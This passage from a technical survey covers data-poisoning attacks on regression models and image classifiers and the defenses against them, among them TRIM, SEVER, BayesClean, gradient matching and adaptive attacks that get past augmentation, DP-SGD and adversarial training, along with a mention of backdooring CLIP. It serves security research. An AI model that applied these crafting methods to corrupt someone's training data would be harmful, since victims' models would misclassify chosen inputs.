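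A bigger reservation is that, while Koh and colleagues' attacker adds points only once, before training, this attacker sees the network's parameters at every step and supplies new images each time. Bouaziz and colleagues call that threat model impractical for now, and say they chose it to compare images with gradients on equal terms. The attack also became weaker when the images had to stay close to real ones, and a defender who kept the best model from before the collapse limited the damage.

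## Regression that trims the worst-fitting points

A regression model predicts a number, such as a drug dose or a house price. The usual training loss for one example is the squared residual, which is the square of the difference between the predicted number and the recorded one (the response). Unlike a false class label, a false response can be only slightly wrong, which gives the attacker some extra freedom.

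The loss filter for classifiers scores the data once, using a model that the poison has already distorted. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) proposed TRIM, a defense for linear regression that repeatedly drops the worst-fitting points, refits the model and scores all the data again. The aim is for each fit to be less distorted than the last.

### How TRIM works

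The defender has $N$ points and assumes that $n$ of them are clean. TRIM then goes through four steps:

1. Pick $n$ points at random and fit the regression to them.
2. Compute the residual of all $N$ points under this model, including the points left out of the fit.
3. Keep the $n$ points with the smallest residuals and refit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss on the kept points stops falling.

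A point that TRIM drops in one round can return in a later one. The procedure is an attempt to solve

$$\min_{\theta,\; I}\; L(D_I,\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |I|=n$$

where $D_I$ is the subset that TRIM keeps and $L$ is its mean squared residual plus any regularization penalty. Checking every possible subset would take far too long. But choosing the best subset for a fixed model is easy, and so is fitting the best model to a fixed subset, so TRIM alternates between the two. Neither step can raise the loss on the kept points, and the number of subsets is finite, so the algorithm always stops. It may stop at a local minimum. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments it needed a few dozen rounds at most.

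The tests of TRIM used three datasets (doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices), with poison making up 4% to 20% of the training data. The strongest attack uses gradient steps to adjust the features and responses of the poisoned points so that they increase the error of an undefended model as much as possible. At 20% poison, it changed the predicted warfarin dose by a median of 139% under one common type of linear regression. On house prices, it raised the error of another type by a factor of 60. With TRIM, the error on all three datasets stayed within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data.

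The attack's design helps explain this. Jagielski and colleagues show that its gradient steps move a poisoned response away from the original regression line, because more distant points have more influence on the fit. An attacker who ignores TRIM therefore produces points with large residuals, which TRIM is designed to remove.

### An example with ten numbers

Estimating a mean is the simplest regression, with one parameter and no features. In this example, the eight clean values are −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and their mean is 0. The attacker adds two more values, and the defender, who knows this, trims two. To keep the arithmetic short, the first fit uses all ten values instead of a random subset.

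Suppose both poisons are 10. The mean of all ten values is then 2, so the poisons are 8 from the mean and the farthest clean value, −1.5, is 3.5 from it. Trimming removes the poisons, and the estimate returns to 0.

Now suppose both poisons are 1.5, the same as one of the clean values. The mean, which is the estimate with no defense, is 0.3. The values farthest from it are −1.5 and −1, at distances of 1.8 and 1.3, while the poisons are 1.2 away. Trimming removes these two clean values and raises the estimate to 0.6875, which more than doubles the error. Another round changes nothing, since the two excluded values are still the farthest away.

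A better search would not help, because no other choice of eight values gives a lower sum of squared distances within the subset. That sum is about 4.47 for the kept subset and 7 for the eight clean values. The trimmed objective is lower for tighter clusters, and placing two poisons on top of a clean value makes the cluster tighter.

Trimming still limits the attacker. If the defender always found the best subset, two poisoned points at the same value would survive trimming only up to a value of about 2.1, where they would pull the estimate to about 0.84. Without a defense, the attacker can move the mean any distance by choosing a large enough value.

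### What the guarantee covers

Jagielski and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any poison. Let $\epsilon$ be the number of poisoned points per clean point, $\hat\theta$ the exact solution of the trimmed problem, and $\theta^*$ the model trained on the clean data $D_c$ alone. Then there is a subset $D'$ of the clean data, containing a share $1-\epsilon$ of it, for which

$$\text{MSE}(D',\hat\theta)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}\,L(D_c,\theta^*)$$

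where MSE is the mean squared error. The proof is short. The clean data is itself one of the candidate subsets, so the best subset has a loss no higher than that of the clean data. At least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the points in the best subset are clean, and their squared residuals can't add up to more than the total for the subset. Averaging over this smaller number of points gives the factor $1/(1-\epsilon)$.

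With 20 poisoned points per 100 clean points, $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the factor is 1.25, the figure that Jagielski and colleagues highlight. When poison makes up 20% of the whole dataset, the highest rate they tested, $\epsilon$ is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33.

The bound applies to the exact solution, which TRIM may not find, and covers only the clean points in $D'$. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on $D'$ should be close to the error on all the clean data, as long as there is little poison. The ten-number example, where $\epsilon$ is also 0.25, shows how this can fail. The six clean values that survive trimming have a mean squared error of 0.52, below the bound of 1.17. But over all eight clean values the error is 1.35, which is 1.54 times the clean estimate's error, compared with 1.10 times with no defense. Trimming removed the two clean values farthest from the poison, so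 the missing values are not a random sample.

### Guessing how much to trim

Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the number of poisoned points, whereas *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* tests it when the defender has to guess. The experiments put 4% poison into three datasets and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. Error rose when the guess was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed clean points that the model needed. The paper proposes iTrim, which searches for the right share, and finds that it consistently did better than TRIM across 26 datasets. The paper's own attack copies real inputs and moves the responses to the far end of the permitted range, so it too produces the large residuals that trimming handles well.

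Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, suggest assuming 20% poison if the true share is unknown. Their defense, Proda, draws many small groups of points at random and fits a model to each. For each model, it selects the $n$ closest points and refits, then keeps the set with the lowest mean squared error. Proda draws enough groups that at least one is almost certainly free of poison. With 20% poison and a one-in-100,000 chance of failure, this takes 29 groups of five points, or about 800,000 groups of 50. Each group needs more points than the data has features, so this is a serious limitation for data with many features. To keep the computation manageable, they tested Proda with only three to eight features per dataset.

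Proda searches more widely than TRIM, but it also looks for the subset with the lowest error. Wen and colleagues argue that any poison left in that subset must follow the pattern of the clean data and so can do little harm. The two poisons at 1.5 are a counterexample, because the lowest-error subset of the ten numbers contains both.

### Capping the pull, or checking its direction

Huber loss, a much older method from robust statistics, keeps every point. It squares small residuals but grows linearly beyond a threshold, so a distant point's influence on the model stops increasing. With a threshold of 1, the estimate from the ten numbers is 0.4 whether the poisons are at 10 or at 1.5, because both positions are more than 1 from the estimate and so have the same maximum influence. This is much better than 2 but slightly worse than 0.3. The cap also reduces the influence of −1.5 and −1, the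 clean values that pull the estimate down the most.

Published results for Huber loss vary just as much. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, 2% poison raised the average error in predicted warfarin doses from 8.49 to 10.99 for ordinary regularized regression, but only from 8.40 to 8.46 for Huber regression. Against Jagielski and colleagues' optimized attack on house prices, Huber regression had more than three times the error of an undefended model.

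SEVER, a defense by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, looks at gradients instead of losses. A group of poisoned points can move a model only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction. SEVER therefore trains the model, computes each point's gradient $g_i$ and subtracts the average gradient $\bar g$. It then finds the direction $v$ along which the gradients vary most and gives each point the score

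$$\tau_i=\big((g_i-\bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$$

SEVER removes the points with the highest scores, retrains and repeats. If the gradients of the clean points don't vary too much in any direction, it provably ends near a point where the gradient of the true average loss is zero. The remaining error grows with the square root of the poisoned fraction and does not depend on the number of parameters.

With a single parameter there is only one direction and the gradient is proportional to the residual, so SEVER would remove the same values as trimming on the ten numbers. SEVER does better than trimming when there are many parameters. Diakonikolas and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack that makes a regression model predict zero for every input. Under that model, a point's loss is the square of its response, so a poisoned point with an ordinary response has an ordinary loss. On a drug-discovery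 dataset with 410 features and 10% poison, SEVER's error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defenses and 1.23 on clean data. Most of the other filters, including one that removed high-loss points, did worse than removing nothing.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also tuned the two settings of their attack to hurt SEVER as much as possible, and SEVER's error stayed fairly small. This is a better test than most defenses get. However, tuning two settings gives an attacker far less freedom than shaping each poisoned point around the gradient score, and the defender in these experiments knew what fraction of the data was poisoned.

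### Trimmed loss for neural networks

*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) applies the same alternation to neural networks. Its method, ITLM, trains a network, keeps the fixed share of examples with the lowest loss, and retrains on them from new starting parameters. In the early rounds, training stops before the network starts to memorize bad examples.

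For linear models, ITLM provably gets close to the true parameters when the attacker corrupts only the responses and enough of the data is clean. The proof doesn't cover poisoned inputs, and the evidence for neural networks is experimental. On CIFAR-10, with 40% of the labels wrong and all the mislabeled examples in a class given the same false label, ITLM raised accuracy from 62% to 81%, compared with 90% for training on only the correctly labeled examples. It also removed most backdoor images from four poisoned datasets and cut the attack success rate from above 96% to at most 1.3%. Without early stopping, it did poorly on this task.

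These results depend on bad examples having a higher loss early in training. Shen and Sanghavi observed this for their backdoor images but left open when it would not happen. ITLM would keep the backdoor images that Li and colleagues isolated by their low loss early in training.

Even a crude attack can make real points fit worse than poisoned ones if it concentrates on a small part of the data. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) treats TRIM and ITLM as the same algorithm for nonlinear models, and gives an example with clusters of 20 real points each. The attacker adds 30 poisoned points to one cluster. Because the poisoned points outnumber the real ones there, the model fits the poison and TRIM removes the real points as outliers. SEVER failed in a similar way.

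### An attack that weighs damage against detection

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, which Carnerero-Cano and three colleagues published in January 2026, turns the lesson of the poisons at 1.5 into a general attack. The attacker chooses the poisoned set $D_p$ to maximize

$$\alpha\,L(D_{\text{val}},w^*)-(1-\alpha)\,R(D_p)$$

Here $w^*$ is the model trained on the clean and poisoned data together, $L(D_{\text{val}},w^*)$ is its error on clean validation data, and $R$ is the risk of detection. The attacker sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=1$ the attacker considers only damage, and lower values make the poison less conspicuous.

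An obvious choice for $R$ would be the poison's loss under a model trained on clean data. But that loss is lowest on the clean regression line, where a point does no harm. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead shift the clean line up and down by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the clean residuals, and multiply the poison's losses under the two shifted lines:

$$R(D_p)=L(D_p,w_+)\,L(D_p,w_-)$$

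For a single point with residual $r$ from the clean line, this is proportional to $(r^2-\sigma^2)^2$. It is zero when the point lies one standard deviation from the line, an ordinary distance for a clean point. Farther out, it grows with the fourth power of the distance. For a batch of points, the product is zero only if all of them lie on the same shifted line. The formula therefore favors poisons that gather on one side, where they pull the model in the same direction.

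The penalty is a soft version of the loss cap that Koh and colleagues computed from decoy parameters, but it uses the clean model as the reference instead of the poisoned one. It doesn't guarantee that the poison will have normal loss under the defender's final model.

The two terms of the objective can differ in size by orders of magnitude. In a synthetic example without normalization, the poisons were far outside the clean data at $\alpha=1$ but had moved abruptly inside it by $\alpha=0.6$, because the risk term dominated. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore divide the risk by the highest value it reaches in a run with $\alpha=1$. They craft the poison in batches and divide the validation error by its value before the current batch. With both terms normalized, lowering $\alpha$ moves the poison gradually toward the clean data.

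### Defenses that did worse than none

The tests on linear models used four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and appliance energy use. Poison made up as much as 45% of the training data, far more than in most studies. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker who finds a flaw in one model of sensor can often compromise many identical sensors with little extra effort. They compared TRIM, SEVER and Huber loss with no defense, for $\alpha=1$, 0.3 and 0.1.

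Even at $\alpha=1$, where the attacker made no attempt to hide, some defenses reduced the error only when poison made up less than about 15% of the data, and increased it above that. Huber loss did poorly on every dataset except the appliances data. At $\alpha=0.1$, most defenses gave a higher error than an undefended model. Small neural networks tested on the loan and heart-disease data showed a similar pattern. On the loan data, the defenses protected the network even less than they protected the linear model.

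These results are less dramatic than they sound, for two reasons. First, stealthier poison does less damage, so a defense that performs worse than no defense at $\alpha=0.1$ may be useless but not disastrous. Second, TRIM and SEVER discarded 40% of the data in every test, regardless of how much was poisoned, so with 10% poison they threw away clean data amounting to at least 30% of the dataset. Some of the harm at low poison levels therefore probably comes from excessive trimming rather than the attacker's stealth. This doesn't explain the failures of Huber loss, which discards nothing.

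The attacker in these experiments knew the training data and the type of model but not the defense. A defense that fails against such a general-purpose attack would presumably do no better against an attacker who knew its scoring rule and cutoff. Surviving the attack is therefore only weak evidence that a defense would withstand a better-informed attacker. However, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed the risk function with a general kind of defense in mind, one that rejects points with large losses or gradients.

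### Where TRIM breaks down

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues illustrate how large amounts of poison affect TRIM, using synthetic data with one feature and a straight-line relationship. They gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points. It still worked at 20% poison, but above about 24% it began to keep some poisoned points and remove clean ones instead.

They attribute the failure to the poisoned points pulling the fitted line toward themselves. Eventually the clean points are, on average, as far from the line as the poisoned ones, so ranking points by residual no longer separates them. Refitting then makes the problem worse, because each new fit uses a subset with too much poison in it. The 24% figure is specific to this example. With the ten numbers, trimming failed at 20%.

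In robust statistics, trimmed least squares has a much higher figure, a breakdown point of one half. The figures don't conflict, because the breakdown point is the share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Poison that stays near the clean data shifts the estimate by only a limited amount, but this can still be more than the damage without a defense.

### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues proposed a defense of their own, BayesClean, which doesn't need a guess at the share of poison. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which treats the model's weights as uncertain and gives each prediction a variance as well as a mean:

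$$\sigma_*^2=\hat\beta^{-1}+x^\top\Sigma\,x$$

The first term is the estimated noise in the responses, and the second is the uncertainty about the weights, with $\Sigma$ as their covariance matrix. BayesClean learns the noise level from the training data, so poison that doesn't fit the clean pattern raises this estimate and widens the range of responses that count as normal. The defense accepts points near the predicted mean, flags those somewhat farther out for inspection, and rejects the rest.

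In the experiments, the limits were 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations for every dataset, and the defender also rejected the flagged points. This rule is severe because, if it accepts only responses within half a standard deviation of the prediction, it keeps only about 38% of normally distributed clean data. The figure is a rough guide because the published formula compares the absolute values of the response and the upper limit, which doesn't exactly match the band around the prediction described in the text.

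BayesClean roughly matched the other defenses when there was little poison and the attack wasn't stealthy. It did better than most of them once poison passed 20% to 30% of the data, including when the attack was stealthy. Its main competitor was DUTI, which needs a small set of trusted data and did poorly only on the Boston housing data. For neural networks, BayesClean was competitive in most cases, but the error was sometimes higher than with no defense.

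Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested BayesClean against the same three versions of the attack as before, all built against an undefended model, and not against an attacker who knew about BayesClean. Such an attacker could make the defense worse than none, as the ten numbers illustrate. Suppose a simplified version of the rule keeps only values within half a standard deviation of the ordinary mean. With the poisons at 1.5, it keeps 0, 0 and 0.5 and gives an estimate of 0.17, better than both trimming and no defense. But an attacker who knows the rule can move the poisons to 0.5. The mean is then 0.1 and the standard deviation about 0.9, so the rule keeps both poisons, along with 0, 0 and the clean 0.5. The estimate is 0.3, three times the error with no defense.

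## Gradient-matching poisons rebuilt for a known defense

Gradient matching is a targeted poisoning attack on neural networks. The attacker makes small changes to a few correctly labeled training images so that a network trained on them misclassifies one chosen test image. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced the attack and gives the example of someone who wants a luggage scanner to classify one particular bag as safe and can alter only a small part of the scanner's training set. A year later, much the same team published the defense paper *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*.

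Since the bilevel problem is infeasible to solve exactly for a large network, gradient matching replaces it with an easier one.

### Imitating an image that the attacker can't insert

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a certain photograph of an otter as a Labrador retriever. Adding the photograph to the training data with the label "Labrador" would work, because training would lower the loss on that pair, but anyone checking the labels would notice the otter. The attacker instead alters some real Labrador pictures so that training on them changes the network's parameters the way the mislabeled otter would have.

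Each training step moves the parameters $\theta$ against the gradient of the loss. Let $x_t$ be the target image, $y_a$ the attacker's label for it, and $\delta_i$ the change to the $i$-th of $P$ poisoned images. Ideally, the attacker wants

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_t,y_a)\;\approx\;\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

at every $\theta$ that training passes through. This is too much to ask, partly because the lengths of gradients change greatly during training. The attack therefore matches only their direction. Writing $g_a$ for the left side and $g_p$ for the sum on the right, it minimizes

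$$B(\delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_a,\;g_p\rangle}{\|g_a\|\;\|g_p\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $B$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

The attacker trains a surrogate model on clean data, or downloads one, and freezes its parameters. The attacker picks images from the class $y_a$, adds random perturbations and optimizes the perturbations over 250 steps. After each step, the attacker cuts any pixel change that exceeds the perturbation radius back to that radius, which is usually 8 or 16 on a scale of 255. Geiping and colleagues repeat the procedure from eight random starting points, called restarts, and keep the poisons with the lowest $B$.

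The calculation takes little computing time because it involves only the surrogate and the images to be poisoned. MetaPoison, an earlier attack, approximates the bilevel problem by simulating a few training steps on 24 networks, which Geiping and colleagues estimate takes as much computation as 8,893 epochs of normal training. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, they estimate that MetaPoison would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor, whereas gradient matching took less than four hours.

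### Why aligned gradients help the attacker

The victim never tries to minimize the attacker's loss, $L_a(\theta)=\ell(\theta;x_t,y_a)$. But an ordinary training step can lower it anyway. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's whole training loss, $\alpha$ the step size, $\gamma$ the angle between $g$ and $g_a$, and $K$ a limit on how fast $g_a$ can change as the parameters move. A standard inequality from optimization then gives

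$$L_a(\theta-\alpha g)\;\le\;L_a(\theta)-\alpha\,\|g\|\,\|g_a\|\cos\gamma+\frac{\alpha^2K}{2}\|g\|^2$$

If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the middle term lowers the attacker's loss, and for small enough steps it outweighs the last term. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the steps stay small enough and the angle stays clearly below 90 degrees, training approaches a point where $g_a$ is zero. Such a point is usually at least a local minimum of the attacker's loss, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the loss there is low.

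The assumption about the angle is strong because the attacker aligns the gradients at a single setting of the parameters, while the victim's network starts elsewhere and passes through many settings. $g$ also includes all the clean data, which pulls the otter back toward its real class. Geiping and colleagues measured the angle while training an 18-layer network, ResNet-18. The average cosine stayed positive throughout training with the poison, whereas on clean data it was positive early on but then turned negative. With 1% poison and batches of 128 images, over a quarter of the batches contain no poison, so even a small positive average is notable.

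### Do these poisons have ordinary losses?

There are good reasons to expect this. A poisoned image of a Labrador still looks like a Labrador and has the right label, so training on clean Labradors also helps the network label it correctly. The poisons also don't need unusually large gradients, because $B$ doesn't depend on gradient length and the attacker can spread the effect over many images. In CIFAR-10, 1% poison means 500 altered images for a single target.

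A small radius doesn't guarantee a low loss. An attacker who optimizes for misclassification can make an ordinary network get most photographs wrong with a change of 16 steps per pixel. The poison also needs to keep some loss for part of training, as most clean images do, because a perfectly fitted example has no influence, just as in logistic regression.

Earlier poisons were more conspicuous. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) measured gradients on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. They overlaid coats on pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress", or pasted white squares on pictures and labeled them "coat". These poisons had larger gradients than clean pictures. But in both kinds of poison, the picture partly contradicts its label, and gradient matching avoids this contradiction.

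The best evidence about the losses of gradient-matching poisons is indirect. Geiping and colleagues looked at the poisons' features, the internal description of an image that the network's last layer uses to make its prediction. They poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10, or 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one class, and applied an outlier filter. When the filter removed 500 images from the class, 248 were poisoned, compared with 200 for random removal. When it removed 1,000, 467 were poisoned, compared with 400 for random removal. Images with ordinary features and correct labels will usually have ordinary losses too, since the network computes the loss from those features. But the experiment measured distances between features, and the losses of individual poisons would be more direct evidence. Later defenses take other approaches to the same poisons. EPIC drops isolated examples, and friendly noise perturbs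 images during training.

### What the attack achieved in 2020

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned at a radius of 16, the attack succeeded against ResNet-18 in 90% of trials, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison and less than 4% for two older attacks designed to give the poisons the same features as the target. Some targets are much easier to attack than others, so the experimenters averaged over ten random targets and trained eight new networks for each.

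Success fell to 45% at a radius of 8. Poisons crafted on ResNet-18 at this radius succeeded 8% of the time against VGG-11, which has a different architecture. Crafting them on six surrogates, two for each of three architectures, raised that rate to 35%. On ImageNet, changing 0.05% of the images at a radius of 8 gave an 80% success rate against ResNet-18.

The attack also had some effect on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model without revealing its design. With a larger radius of 32, the attacker's label was the top prediction in one of five runs and among the top five in all of them.

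These rates depend on the training schedule. In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained the victim for 160 epochs instead of 40 and measured a rate of 73% in the setting where Geiping and colleagues had found 90%.

### Adapting to augmentation, clipping and noise

Most trainers randomly shift, crop and flip images each time they feed them to the network. This routine, called data augmentation, is meant to improve accuracy, but it also disturbs the perturbations in poisoned images. Poisons crafted without augmentation succeeded in every trial when the victim didn't use it either, but in only 32.5% of trials when the victim did.

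Geiping and colleagues fixed this by augmenting the poisons while crafting them. At every step they randomly shift, crop and sometimes flip each poison, compute $B$ on the result, and follow the gradient back through these operations to the original pixels. Over many steps, this favors perturbations that work under most random draws. The success rate rose to 91.25%. Tests of only the first version would have made cropping and flipping look like a fairly good defense.

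Hong and colleagues proposed gradient shaping as a defense because every poison, whatever the attack, must act through its gradient. The defender clips the gradients, which limits their length, and adds random noise to them. Both steps come from differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one example. In Hong and colleagues' tests, DP-SGD halved the drop in accuracy from random label flipping and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poison.

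Geiping and colleagues tested clipping gradients and adding noise as a defense against gradient matching on CIFAR-10. To reduce the attack's success rate below 15%, they had to give up more than 20 percentage points of accuracy. The attacker can also adapt by applying the same clipping and noise to the poison's gradient while crafting the poison, with new noise each time $B$ is computed. However, these experiments clipped the average gradient of a batch. True DP-SGD clips each example's gradient separately, which limits the influence of a single poison more directly.

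Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, compared this defense with stronger forms of augmentation:

- Mixup blends two images and their labels. A four-way version blends four.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas.
- Cutout blacks out a random patch.
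- MaxUp makes several augmented versions of an image, here four cutouts, and trains on the one with the highest loss. This makes it a loss-based defense, similar to adversarial training.

The adaptive attack on each augmentation used a surrogate trained with the same augmentation as the victim. The attack on DP-SGD used a crafting gradient adapted as in *Witches' Brew*. All tests used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with 1% poison and a radius of 16.

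| Victim's training | Success, ordinary attack | Success, adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

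Three defenses looked nearly perfect against the ordinary attack, but two of them failed in at least 40% of trials against the adaptive one. MaxUp did best, though it lowered accuracy by six points.

CutMix is the only defense against which adapting the attack made it less effective. Borgnia and colleagues think this is because the attacker can't know where the pasted patch will land. But the attacker doesn't know the position of a random crop either, and *Witches' Brew* handled this by sampling many crops during crafting. An attack that passed the poisons through CutMix in the same way might do better than 60%. An attacker who knows about CutMix can also still use the ordinary attack, so the fairer figure for CutMix is 75%, about the same as for mixup.

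The exact numbers are uncertain. Borgnia and colleagues describe them as averages over 20 runs, each with a new network, but then every rate should be a multiple of 5%, which rules out the reported 1%. Either way, a gap of 15 points may well be due to chance.

### Training on simulated poisons

The defense in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* runs gradient matching against the network during training. In each batch, it randomly assigns about three quarters of the images as poisons and the rest as targets, then perturbs the poisons for five steps to make the current network misclassify the targets. It then trains the network on all the images with their original labels, so that the network learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poison.

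Geiping and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, again with 1% poison and a radius of 16. For the adaptive attack, they retrained the surrogate with the same defense and hyperparameters as the victim, so that the attacker could estimate the target's gradient on a similar network. Each of the 20 trials used a different random target and a newly trained victim. The attack succeeded in 90% of trials without the defense and in none with it.

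With no successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The defense lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and increased training time from 16 minutes to more than four hours.

The attack's success rate rose when the attacker poisoned more of the data, up to the entire class of 5,000 images, but stayed below the rate without the defense. The defense also reduced MetaPoison's success rate from 69.5% to 10%, although that test used ready-made poisons that were not adapted to the defense. The defense did worst against an older attack that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space. When the victim retrained only the last layer, this attack succeeded in 40% of trials with the defense and 90% without it.

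Plots of the features suggest how the defense works. The defended network tended to classify poisons whose features resembled the target's as the target's true class, which contradicts the poisons' own labels. Those poisons would therefore have a high loss in the defended network, although the same images can have a low loss in ordinary training.

### Gradient masking, or a poorly optimized attack?

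Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes gradients so uninformative that an attacker who follows them can't find a harmful input, even if one exists. *Witches' Brew* and most other attacks on neural networks depend on gradients, so masking can make a weak defense look strong. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) warns that adaptive attacks may get around masking.

When Geiping and colleagues ran their defense's procedure on the poisons during crafting, they got a weaker attack, which they blame on gradient masking. The result of zero successes comes from the version with the retrained surrogate, which omits this step. But the adaptation that failed had looked stronger, which raises the question of how hard they tried to strengthen the attack.

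The failure alone is weak evidence of robustness. The defense picks random targets and then perturbs the poisons for five steps, so the gradient the attacker follows changes from one draw to the next. Averaging over many draws would give a steadier direction but would take more computation. Geiping and colleagues used only about 240 steps and a single restart in these tests, compared with eight restarts in *Witches' Brew*. They considered the benefit of restarts minor, but restarts may help more when the optimization is difficult.

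Attackers can make poisons more effective against a known defense by including that defense when they craft the poisons. Redrawing the noise at each step helped against gradient shaping. Geiping and colleagues also found that adding adversarial noise during crafting could defeat adversarial training when the defender's radius was smaller than the attacker's.

*GARD* (2026) avoids computing gradients through the defense. It studies backdoors in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and a defense that tries to remove them by further training. Every five steps, the attacker copies the current model, applies two steps of the defense to the copy, computes the attack's gradient on the copy and adds it to the gradient for the original. A data poisoner can't train the backdoored model directly, as this attacker does, but could compute the target's gradient on several partly defended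 surrogates instead of running the defense on the poisons.

Research on test-time attacks gives some support for retraining the surrogate. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that the gradients of robust networks resemble those of other robust networks more than those of ordinary ones. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that attacks work better on average when the surrogate and the target model are either both defended or both undefended. But the benefit can be small. In *RobustBlack*, using a robust surrogate raised success by at most 6.4%, and the best such attack on the strongest defense succeeded only 12.5% of the time.

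Two checks would help show whether an attack failed because the defense is robust or because the optimization was poor. One is the value of $B$ that the attacker reaches on the defended surrogate. If it stays close to 1, the optimizer has failed to align the gradients, and the test provides little evidence about the defense. If the gradients match well but the victim still classifies the target correctly, the failure can be attributed to the defense. The other check is to keep raising the perturbation radius. With no limit on the radius, a poison can become a copy of the target with the wrong label, so an attack that still fails is probably broken. The higher success rates with more poison are a partial check of this kind and suggest that the adaptive attack wasn't completely broken.

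On this evidence, the defense stops an attacker who retrains the surrogate but otherwise runs the standard attack. It is less clear whether it would stop an attacker who put much more effort into the optimization.

### Matching gradients against adversarial training

Standard adversarial training poses a different problem for the attacker, because the victim trains on a perturbed version of the poison, whose gradient may point in another direction. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) changed gradient matching in two ways to address this.

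First, they use a surrogate that has itself gone through adversarial training. Second, they try to make the poison its own worst case. If an image already has the highest loss in its neighborhood, the defender's search for a worse one will end up close to where it started, and the matched gradient will survive. They therefore minimize

$$B(\delta,\theta_r)\;-\;\lambda\,\ell(\theta_r;x+\delta,y)$$

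where $\theta_r$ are the robust surrogate's parameters and the loss is averaged over the poisons. The second term rewards poisons with a higher loss, but its weight $\lambda$ is only 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

This shortcut replaces a nested optimization, but it is only a heuristic because its derivation relies on the triangle inequality, which one minus the cosine doesn't satisfy. For example, two successive 45-degree turns in the same direction give 0.29 each, which adds up to less than the 1 given by a single 90-degree turn.

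The attack outperformed *Witches' Brew* when both had a radius of 16 and the victim trained with a radius of 2. On CIFAR-10 with 4% poison, it succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 0% for *Witches' Brew*. On Tiny ImageNet with 0.5% poison, the rates were 97.5% and 32.5%. Each of these figures comes from ten targets and four victim networks per target. Two faster variants of adversarial training were little better than the standard one at stopping the attack, which succeeded 56.7% of the time against each.

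This is consistent with the guarantee for adversarial training that Tao and colleagues described, which requires the defender's radius to be at least as large as the attacker's. Here the attacker's radius was eight times the defender's. Matching it would substantially lower clean accuracy. When Geiping and colleagues tried adversarial training against a feature-based attack on the last layer, clean accuracy fell from 92% to 78% at a radius of 8 and to 59% at 16.

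The second term in Zhang and colleagues' attack could also expose the poisons to a filter that removes high-loss points, because it pushes them toward a locally maximal loss. The small weights may keep this effect slight, but a defender who combined adversarial training with such a filter would be harder to attack than the one in these experiments.

The poisons also work less well when the attacker wrongly guesses the victim's architecture or training method. None of the poisons crafted on ResNet-18 made a VGG-11 victim misclassify the unaltered target as intended, on either dataset. Against ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the new poisons succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 95% for *Witches' Brew*. Zhang and colleagues suggest that robust and ordinary networks rely on different features of an image.

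Training length also mattered. With one poisoned dataset, the attack never succeeded after 40 epochs, but succeeded in 62.5% of runs after 60 and in all of them after 80. Over these longer runs, the network's accuracy on adversarially perturbed test images peaked and then declined, which is called robust overfitting. Stopping before the decline is a simple precaution, but the attack's 62.5% average success rate on CIFAR-10 comes from networks trained for only 40 epochs.

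### Preparing for an unknown training run

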